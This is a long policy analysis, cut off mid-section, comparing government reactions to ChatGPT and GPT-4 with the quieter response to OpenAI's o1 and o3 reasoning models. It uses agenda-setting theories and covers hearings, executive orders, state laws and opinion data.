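# Why OpenAI's o1 and o3 drew less policy reaction than ChatGPT and GPT-4

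## The question, the models and five possible explanations

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released a language model called o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. Both did far better than earlier models on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming, yet governments did little that anyone can trace to either. Governments had reacted more to ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023. By the end of 2023, the US Congress had held hearings on AI, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order, Britain had hosted an international summit, and both countries had set up institutes to test advanced models.

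o1 and o3 did draw less policy reaction, but some responses came late, from US states, or in a form that nobody labelled a response to o1. The later advance may also have been smaller in the respects most people care about. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who argued that the world was overlooking AI progress, conceded in TIME in January 2025 that the past year's gains might not equal the jump in overall performance from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-4. If so, the smaller advance explains part of the difference in reaction without any political cause.

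### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing by having it predict the next word or fragment of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the prediction. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. GPT-4, which was built this way, begins its answer at once and uses roughly the same amount of computation on each word, whether the user wants a recipe or a proof. Users found that asking it to write out its steps helped up to a point.

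o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model goes through an extra stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The developer supplies problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and those that end in the right answer earn a reward, which makes similar reasoning more likely in future attempts. Over many rounds, the reasoning tends to get longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. When the trained model is asked a question, it writes out long reasoning of this kind before it replies, most of which the user doesn't see. Accuracy tends to rise with the amount of computation used for this reasoning.

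The training method also helps explain why the gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where checkable answers are much more common than in, say, writing a difficult letter. In *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, Lovely wrote that o3 had improved only slightly on everyday tasks while its scores on technical tests had risen sharply, so people outside those fields saw little of the progress.

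Those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models. One of them, GPQA, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can usually answer but other people usually can't, even after searching the web for half an hour. GPT-4 did little better than guessing, while o1 did about as well as the specialists. Few people have reason to ask such questions, so few could have noticed the improvement.

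### What counts as a policy reaction

A policy reaction is an official act (a law, an order, a hearing, an agreement or a new body) that can be linked to an AI advance, either because its authors made the link or because the timing and content of the record support it. Separating four levels of reaction is useful because the claim that "governments reacted" can be true at one level and false at the next.

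The lowest level is attention, which covers news coverage, posts, poll answers and worry among officials, and is not yet a policy reaction. The next level is talk, which covers hearings, speeches and non-binding declarations. The third is proposals, meaning bills and draft rules. The highest is binding acts, which change what somebody must do or give an agency a duty and the staff to carry it out.

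Reaction can be strong at one level and weak at another. Specialists paid attention to o3 at once. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024), three legal scholars, published an article on 23 December, three days after the announcement, that treated the model as a major leap and asked whether society would be ready for artificial general intelligence. Their attention was informed, but no official had acted. Members of the US Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 introduced at least 150 AI-related bills, and counting those bills would suggest much more activity than counting the laws that Congress passed.

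In Sweden, the debate about AI and the lawmaking took place in different places. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, collected newspaper opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Academics had written 31 of them and politicians 14. The Swedish parliament said fairly little about AI while the European Union was writing the law. The sample is small, and politicians also speak outside the opinion pages. Still, it suggests that the amount of public debate may be a poor guide to how much policy is being made.

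It is easier to count the policy actions that followed an AI advance than to show that the advance caused them. The EU's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not deal well with general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, an article from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, says that the institute and others raised this gap in a consultation in August 2021, and that ChatGPT then made it "politically impossible to ignore". The institute has an interest in having been right early, but the date of the consultation is on record. ChatGPT therefore pushed forward the rules on general-purpose models, but it did not cause the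 Act itself.

US federal officials also had earlier work on AI to draw on in 2023. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government had assembled between 2016 and 2020.

A claim that an AI advance caused a policy response is more than a guess if policymakers name the advance, the response addresses something the advance changed, or a stalled draft starts to move soon afterwards. A lack of response calls for the same caution, because laws take years and the absence of one a few weeks after o1 proves little about the model's effect.

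### Focusing events, policy windows and the issue-attention cycle

Political scientists have long studied how problems gain and lose official attention. Three of their ideas give some guidance on how a second advance in AI should affect that attention, though the resulting predictions do not all agree.

The first is the focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that helps a problem get the attention of people in government. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his version. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It is called "potential"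 because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will focus attention.

These conditions are so strict that DeLeo and colleagues conclude even COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition, because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area.

ChatGPT's launch partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it suggested harm at most. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) still calls it a focusing event, arguing that companies can stage such events as well as suffer them. The paper studied 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted in the two months after the launch. It argues that the free web page was crucial because it let people judge AI from their own use. OpenAI's image generator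 DALL·E had caused much less discussion, and the paper suggests three likely but untested reasons: text matters to more occupations than pictures do, machine-written text is harder to spot, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI brought the technology into widely used products. The conversation on Twitter grew more critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined later rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

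o1 and o3 fit the definition worse. News of them reached specialists first, largely as benchmark scores. In Kingdon's vocabulary a score is an indicator, a statistic that tracks a changing problem, and indicators often fail to move anyone until an event comes along. There are exceptions. DeLeo and colleagues point to the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when case numbers climbed so fast that they worked much like a sudden disaster. They also cite research that single events tend not to open the way to policy change, which comes as experience of a problem accumulates. On that finding a second advance should have drawn more reaction than the first.

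Kingdon's other idea is the policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Three streams run side by side: problems competing for attention, proposals that people inside and outside government have worked up, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally the three coincide and a window opens, during which an advocate can join a problem to a ready proposal and get it onto the agenda. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress how short the window is. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already, and most windows close unused.

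By late 2024 the stream of proposals was much fuller than in 2022, with bills, draft standards and new institutes available, so a problem raised by a second advance should have been easier to act on if the politics allowed it. This prediction depends mostly on the politics, and here the framework has a known weakness. Critics cited by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis complain that scholars apply it loosely and define its terms in different ways. Anyone can explain an absence of policy afterwards by saying that no window was open, so the idea is useful only if one specifies which stream was missing and how one could tell.

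Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* dates the opening of the policy window for AI to 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared. Advocates of safety rules therefore had to argue for regulating systems that did not yet exist.

The oldest of the three ideas predicts a fading response most directly. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the pre-problem stage, experts may be alarmed but the public is not. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery" and great confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a fix would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer issue draws the news coverage.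 In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, though interest occasionally returns.

AI is easy to place on this curve: experts worried before ChatGPT, the public became alarmed in 2023, and o1 arrived as attention was declining. Downs would therefore expect a weaker public response to o1. But he also argued that bodies and programmes founded at the height of concern almost always survive, and that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention than one the public has yet to discover. A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that official activity peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. For AI, that would put the peak in 2023 or early 2024, regardless of what later models could do.

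Downs was writing about continuing American problems, such as pollution and poverty, whose real condition changed slowly while attention rose and fell. His account fits AI less well, because AI itself was changing quickly. The claim that people were bored with a system that could do what last year's chatbot could not is stronger than the claim that they were bored with that chatbot, and it needs its own evidence.

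### The five explanations

Each of the five explanations in the table accounts for the quiet of late 2024. They differ in what should have happened afterwards.

| Explanation | Why o1 and o3 drew little reaction | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Few people could see or use what had improved | A reaction once ordinary people can use the advance | Wide use and still no reaction |
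| Election | The US campaign and change of government took up attention and time | A reaction after the transition | A settled new government that still does not react |
| Habituation | Officials, journalists and the public were used to news of AI advances | Ever weaker reactions, under any government | A strong reaction to a later advance |
| Coalition | Those who came to power wanted faster AI development and opposed safety rules | Resistance to such rules while they hold power, and action where others govern | Equal quiet everywhere, or safety rules from the coalition itself |
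| Threat | Test scores showed no concrete danger that an existing agency had to handle | A reaction to a demonstrated danger, even without public release | A demonstrated danger that officials ignore |

Lovely is the clearest advocate of the visibility explanation. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* he worried that politicians and the public would ignore progress they could not see firsthand. The events of 2023 lend this some support. Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met lawmakers that May and amused them by having ChatGPT write a speech to deliver in the chamber. A solution to a graduate physics problem would have engaged them less. But officials have advisers who can interpret benchmark results, and articles like that of Frazier and colleagues were available to them. The explanation therefore has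 to claim that governments act on shared public experience and that expert warnings are a poor substitute for it.

The election explanation was stated in advance, which counts in its favor. The International Bar Association's *US and EU policymakers move to regulate after industry rings alarm bells* quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a public interest group in Washington, who predicted in 2023 that Congress would pass no comprehensive framework that year and that action the next year would run into "presidential election politics". A US campaign can explain delay in Washington, but it explains much less about London or Brussels, where voters had gone to the polls before o1 came out.

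The habituation explanation applies Downs's issue-attention cycle to a series of product launches. Its prediction is the boldest of the five because a single strong reaction to a later model would be serious evidence against it.

The coalition explanation depends on a change in American politics. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of US state legislators with case studies of state laws, found that both parties broadly supported AI regulation in the early years of AI policy, even the more controversial kinds. Hostility to safety rules therefore developed later. It did not simply follow party lines, which is why "coalition" is a better word than "party". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts how eight Democratic members of Congress opposed a Californian safety bill in August 2024 because of what it might do to the state's economy.

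Many people who worry about AI hope that a "warning shot", a limited accident or a frightening demonstration, would make governments act. The threat explanation rests on this hope, but it is unclear how well founded it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions which warning shots would matter to which decision makers, and how one could lead to useful change.

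*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race in which each competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A catastrophe would harm both competitors equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that makes everyone fear disaster more therefore does not change the incentive to rush. If each competitor thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning shot even speeds up the race. The exception is a warning shot severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability. This is close to the threat explanation, which claims that fear among competitors is not enough and that a danger matters when it reaches an agency with the power and the duty to deal with it.

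Several of the five explanations could be true at once, and their timing makes some of them hard to separate. The coalition explanation cannot account for the first months, because Biden was still president when OpenAI released o1 and announced o3. The election explanation stops applying soon after January 2025, just as the coalition explanation begins to apply. Continued quiet in Washington after that date would fit both the coalition and habituation explanations, and only the actions of US states and other governments could distinguish them. The visibility and threat explanations are also hard to separate, because both predict a reaction to a dangerous model that is widely used. The reaction to a dangerous model that the public cannot use would show which explanation fits better.

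## November 2022 to December 2023: what followed ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public website on 30 November 2022, and it reached a million users in about five days, Fortune (2023) reported. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, noted that UBS relied on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, not OpenAI's own count. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its launch.

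Most of the official response came after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. An open letter dated 22 March, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages and had leaked some customers' details earlier that month. It lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

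In early April an aide typed prompts into ChatGPT in the Oval Office while President Biden watched. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* reports that the aide asked it to summarize a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, Biden's home state, as a Bruce Springsteen song. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, recalled his reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that". She said he later asked his team to address the risks, and Business Insider (2024) traces the October executive order to that request.

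A Senate subcommittee questioned Altman on 16 May. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of rival developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

On 21 July seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and securing their models and labelling AI-generated content. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said the administration was already developing an executive order. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed meetings called Insight Forums, where senators heard from company heads, researchers, unions and campaigners.

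Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million earlier in the year, and its American counterpart began work that November. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December.

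### How long each step took

The table counts the days from each product to each event and uses the four levels of reaction set out earlier.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter asks for a pause | 112 | 8 | Attention |
| 31 March | Italy acts against ChatGPT | 121 | 17 | Binding act |
| 11 April | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 | 28 | Proposal |
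| 16 May | Senate hearing with Altman | 167 | 63 | Talk |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk | 181 | 77 | Attention |
| 13 July | China publishes its final rules | 225 | 121 | Binding act |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments at the White House | 233 | 129 | Talk |
| 13 September | First Insight Forum | 287 | 183 | Talk |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 334 | 230 | Binding act |
| 1 November | Bletchley summit opens | 336 | 232 | Talk |
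| 8 December | Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 373 | 269 | Proposal, law in 2024 |

Of the governments that took binding action, Italy acted fastest, because its regulator already had a duty to enforce the EU's data protection regulation. The United States had no such law for AI, and its first binding action came eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. If Washington had reacted as quickly as it did to ChatGPT, a Senate hearing would have followed on 26 February 2025 and an executive order on 12 August 2025. Both dates fall after Biden left office, so even at that pace, almost no reaction to o1 would have been visible during his term.

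### What the executive order required

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was the most substantial American measure of the period. It set out eight principles, on subjects including safety, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part placed duties on AI companies.

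That part applied to what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and is useful in many settings. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

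- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards to the product, because the order looked at what the underlying model could do.

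Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing such models to report to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their planned training, how they would protect the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously.

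Nobody could yet measure "serious risk" well enough to say which models qualified, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. It covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach the general threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training below that threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

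The order required companies to report information to the government, but they did not need a licence, and no official could stop a release. The requirement also rested on the president's signature alone, and the Federal Register (2025) already describes the order as revoked.

### Measures that were already under way

Governments had begun some of the policies credited to ChatGPT before it existed, most clearly in China. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) point out that China had adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on AI-generated fakes in 2022. The generative AI measures of July 2023 were the third in this series, and their main purpose, keeping forbidden content off the internet, predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably had more influence on when the measures were issued than on what they were meant to achieve.

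The Chinese rules also became milder between April and July. The draft required providers to guarantee that training data and outputs were true, and it covered research as well as products. The final version dropped that guarantee, added articles on promoting the industry, and applied only to services open to the public in mainland China. Concern about falling behind in AI had softened a safety rule, and China had no election or organised opposition that could otherwise explain the change.

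In the first half of 2022, France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. On 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's launch, the EU's member governments adopted a common position that already covered such models. They had settled the text too early for ChatGPT to have shaped it. The agreement of December 2023 went much further. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to publish information about its training data and energy use. Providers of models that posed "systemic risks" would also have to evaluate the models, protect them against cyberattack and manage the risks. One criterion for systemic risk was the computing power used in training, as in the American order.

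The boom that followed ChatGPT made the rules seem urgent, but it also created new opponents of them. Kraus recounts that in late 2023 France, now joined by Germany and Italy, argued against binding rules for general-purpose models and in favour of self-regulation. The French start-up Mistral, a product of the boom, had raised €105 million that June. It had access to the government through one of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who warned that the costs of compliance "could kill Mistral".

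In the United States, the executive order cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, voluntary guidelines that the White House published in October 2022, and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Both dealt mainly with how people use AI, for instance in hiring or lending, and neither contained anything like the order's duty to report on powerful models. The voluntary commitments, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes were also new in 2023, and make up most of what one can fairly call a reaction.

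### The Senate hearing and the politics of trying it yourself

The hearing of 16 May shows how a consumer product became a political issue. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, opened it by playing a recording of a short speech in what sounded like his voice. ChatGPT had written the text, and voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

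The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that several of his colleagues had run their own tests. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and used it to press Altman about paying musicians. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for elections, had asked for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota. ChatGPT's draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, a made-up address. Mazie Hirono's staff had generated a speech in her style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and it was good enough that she joked about no longer needing them.

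Each senator had found something in ChatGPT that related to a subject they already worked on. ChatGPT made this easy because it can write about any topic and no expert is needed to interpret the result. The episode favours the visibility explanation, though the senators had also chosen tests that would make their points.

In May 2023, senators were frank about how little they knew about AI. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and that this might not stop them from regulating it enthusiastically. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the Senate was built to slow things down, and he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. This lack of knowledge led senators to look for someone else to do the job rather than wait. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wanted an agency "more nimble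 and smarter than Congress" that could issue and revoke licences.

Regret about social media also made senators want to act on AI. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to do better on AI. Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons made similar arguments. Senators of both parties had spent years on harm to children online and had passed little legislation, so when they turned to AI, they already believed that Congress should act early.

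The companies' attitude surprised Durbin most. He could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits of compliance by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who sat beside Altman, asked for a safety review before wide release, similar to the one for new medicines.

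The industry asked for only limited regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for more powerful future systems, so the rule he proposed would not have applied to the product he was selling. Fortune (2023), reporting on the day of the hearing, noted that technology leaders who welcomed oversight had also warned against heavy-handed rules. Still, because the industry's best-known figure had asked for regulation, a senator could call for it without facing the usual complaint that it would destroy an American industry. In 2023 no legislator had to vote against OpenAI and the other companies, though they later changed their message.

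### ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the warnings

Policymakers mostly credited ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Biden's aides tell a similar story about the Oval Office demonstration. The evidence is good by the test set out earlier, which is whether officials name the advance. It is imperfect because aides have reason to prefer an anecdote about a curious president to an account of staff work already in progress.

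GPT-4's effect is harder to separate from ChatGPT's. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying users inside ChatGPT, and officials spoke of the two together, as Blumenthal did when he compared "ChatGPT and GPT-4" to the first mobile phones. GPT-4 did set off the pause letter, which Fortune described as a response to its release. Italy's order came 17 days after GPT-4, but its complaints about personal data would have applied equally to the older model. GPT-4 probably sped up the policy reaction by showing, within four months of ChatGPT's release, that the technology was still advancing.

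GPT-4 is in one way a better comparison for o1 than ChatGPT is, because GPT-4 and o1 were both stronger models inside a product that people already knew. But GPT-4 arrived 104 days after ChatGPT, while the public was still discovering the product, whereas o1 arrived more than 21 months after it.

The expert warnings explain the timing less well. The extinction statement appeared two weeks after the hearing, so it cannot have caused the hearing. Researchers had also warned about advanced AI for years before 2022 without getting senators to convene to discuss it. There is some evidence, though, that experts reached the White House early. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* is an unsigned profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy. It describes him hosting Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues in spring 2023. By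 then, Reed was starting to think that the public was not alarmed enough.

ChatGPT best explains when governments acted, but the experts' warnings explain much of what the measures said. The executive order required companies to report red-team results on biological weapons and self-copying software, and the code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies published that October also mentions self-replication. Watching a chatbot imitate Springsteen would not lead anyone to these concerns. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the popularity of generative AI shifted attention in Washington from harmful uses of AI to the capabilities of the models. Specialists had already been arguing for that shift, and some of them worked at the companies that Biden's staff consulted.

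Biden's attention to AI lasted well beyond the first demonstration. His cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, according to Fortune (2023), and in the last week of October a 30-minute session on the draft order ran to 70 minutes. That week he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the choice of a new House speaker. Other urgent business did not crowd out AI in 2023, which counts against the broadest form of the election explanation. But a campaign also changes what politicians want to be seen doing, and the next presidential election was still a year away.

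### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A survey of local officials gives a better idea of how far opinion moved than statements by a few prominent senators and presidential aides. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares how elected officials of American counties, towns and townships answered the same questions in spring 2022 and in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and collected 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second.

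| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |

The overall increase remains after adjusting for party, age, education, sex, race and type of place. The larger rise among Republicans is less certain, because although it is striking in the raw percentages, the difference between the parties' trends was not statistically significant. The figures do indicate that a majority of Republican local officials favoured regulation in mid-2023, up from a minority a year earlier.

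Although officials had become more willing to say that government should act, their support for specific measures, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots, did not change significantly between the two waves. Neither did their expectations about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance or democracy up to 2050. Across both waves, about half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to in the next few years. General support for action can help a law pass, but it may not last once people argue about what the law would cost.

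The survey's two waves questioned different people, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. Local officials may not think like members of Congress, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. ChatGPT, GPT-4, rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and the pause letter all appeared between the waves, and the second wave overlapped with the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues therefore say they cannot rule out other influences. They still thought it reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advanced. The releases of o1 and o3 would later test that forecast.

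Legislators also introduced more AI bills in 2023. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Christodorescu and colleagues give "more than 50" for the year to October 2023, along with more than a dozen hearings. These are separate counts, and what qualifies as an AI bill is partly a matter of judgment, so the rise within one count is more informative than either total. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before.

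The states enacted 14 of their 191 AI bills, or about 7%. Most of the 14 either dealt with a single use of AI, such as faked political advertising or police work, or set up a group to study AI. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law, and the licensing agency that Altman, Marcus and Graham had all supported in May still did not exist in December. The main federal duty on AI developers was the reporting rule in Biden's order.

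## January to August 2024: AI becomes a familiar issue with organised opponents

In the eight months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, AI became an ordinary political issue, with bills in most American states and a growing number of lobbyists. If familiarity with AI explains the limited policy reaction to o1, its effects should already have been visible in those months.

Habituation can mean three things. Officials and the public may have paid less attention to AI. They may have found new models less surprising because recent ones had brought little new. Or they may have become less willing to take an expert's word that the next model would be dangerous. Each meaning needs its own evidence, since a person can follow a subject closely and still be tired of warnings about it.

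### Attention kept rising

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) includes a count of the legislative sessions in 75 countries and territories at which someone mentioned AI. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) continues several of the American counts. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of public opinion, the latest of which questioned 5,023 adults in June 2025. The table has a dash where the reports give no figure.

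| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI-related laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| AI-related bills proposed in Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI-related federal regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| US adults who have heard "a lot" about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
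| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Most of these counts rose in 2024, which is evidence against simple fatigue. The number of witnesses in Congress fell between 2023 and 2025, but it remained more than five times the 2022 figure and far above the five in 2017.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by about seven points every year, while the share who felt more concerned than excited jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off at half. Learning more about AI after 2023 did not, on balance, make people more worried. This is the best sign in the public data that people were getting used to AI, although their concern did not fade.

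Stanford's count of laws includes some that mention AI only in passing, because it searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence". A separate count of state laws for 2023 found 14 where Stanford found 49. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the state legislation tracker MultiState, lists 99 laws out of 634 bills in 2024 and 144 out of 1,208 in 2025. MultiState's totals differ from Stanford's, but both rose. Stanford's tally of federal regulations includes orders that remove rules as well as orders that create them, so the steady figure for 2025 doesn't show how strict the rules were.

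Many of the new state laws dealt with particular uses of AI. Before 2024, five states had laws against AI-generated deception in elections, and 12 more introduced them that year. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and housing. A model that was better at mathematics would not have made either kind of law more urgent. Congress, which was better placed to regulate the most powerful models, passed four of the 221 AI bills before it in 2024.

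Parliaments elsewhere also talked more about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, for terms related to AI and automation. These terms appeared in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Their search was deliberately broad and caught some irrelevant speeches, but this would distort the trend only if the share of false matches had changed.

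Chueri and Törnberg focused mainly on AI and work, the subject of 18% of the AI speeches in 2023 and 34% in 2026. Of the responses proposed in those speeches, 55% were to promote or invest in AI and 22% were to regulate or restrict it. Although the figures do not cover debates about catastrophic risk, they show that a parliament can pay more attention to AI without becoming more inclined to restrain it.

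### How much attention a single launch drew

Annual totals can rise even if each new model draws less reaction than the last, so a test of habituation has to compare launches. ChatGPT's launch set a high baseline. In the sample of news sites studied in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month in the half-year before the launch to 842 a month afterwards. GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which draws on online news from around the world, shows coverage picking up four days after the launch, levelling off, and starting its long climb only on 4 January 2023. Google searches followed almost the same pattern.

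Google searches for OpenAI peaked in the week ending 19 November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, according to Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024*. Fewer people searched for the company's name when it launched GPT-4 or, in May 2024, GPT-4o. A quarrel among executives is easier to follow than an improvement in a model, so this comparison is better evidence of what makes news than of boredom with AI.

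DeepSeek R1 is a more informative case. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like o1, on 20 January 2025. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost roughly $590 billion in market value in a day. AlbaniaTech's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google Trends surge in a week* reports that worldwide searches for DeepSeek exceeded those for ChatGPT that day, by 28 to 25 on Google's relative scale.

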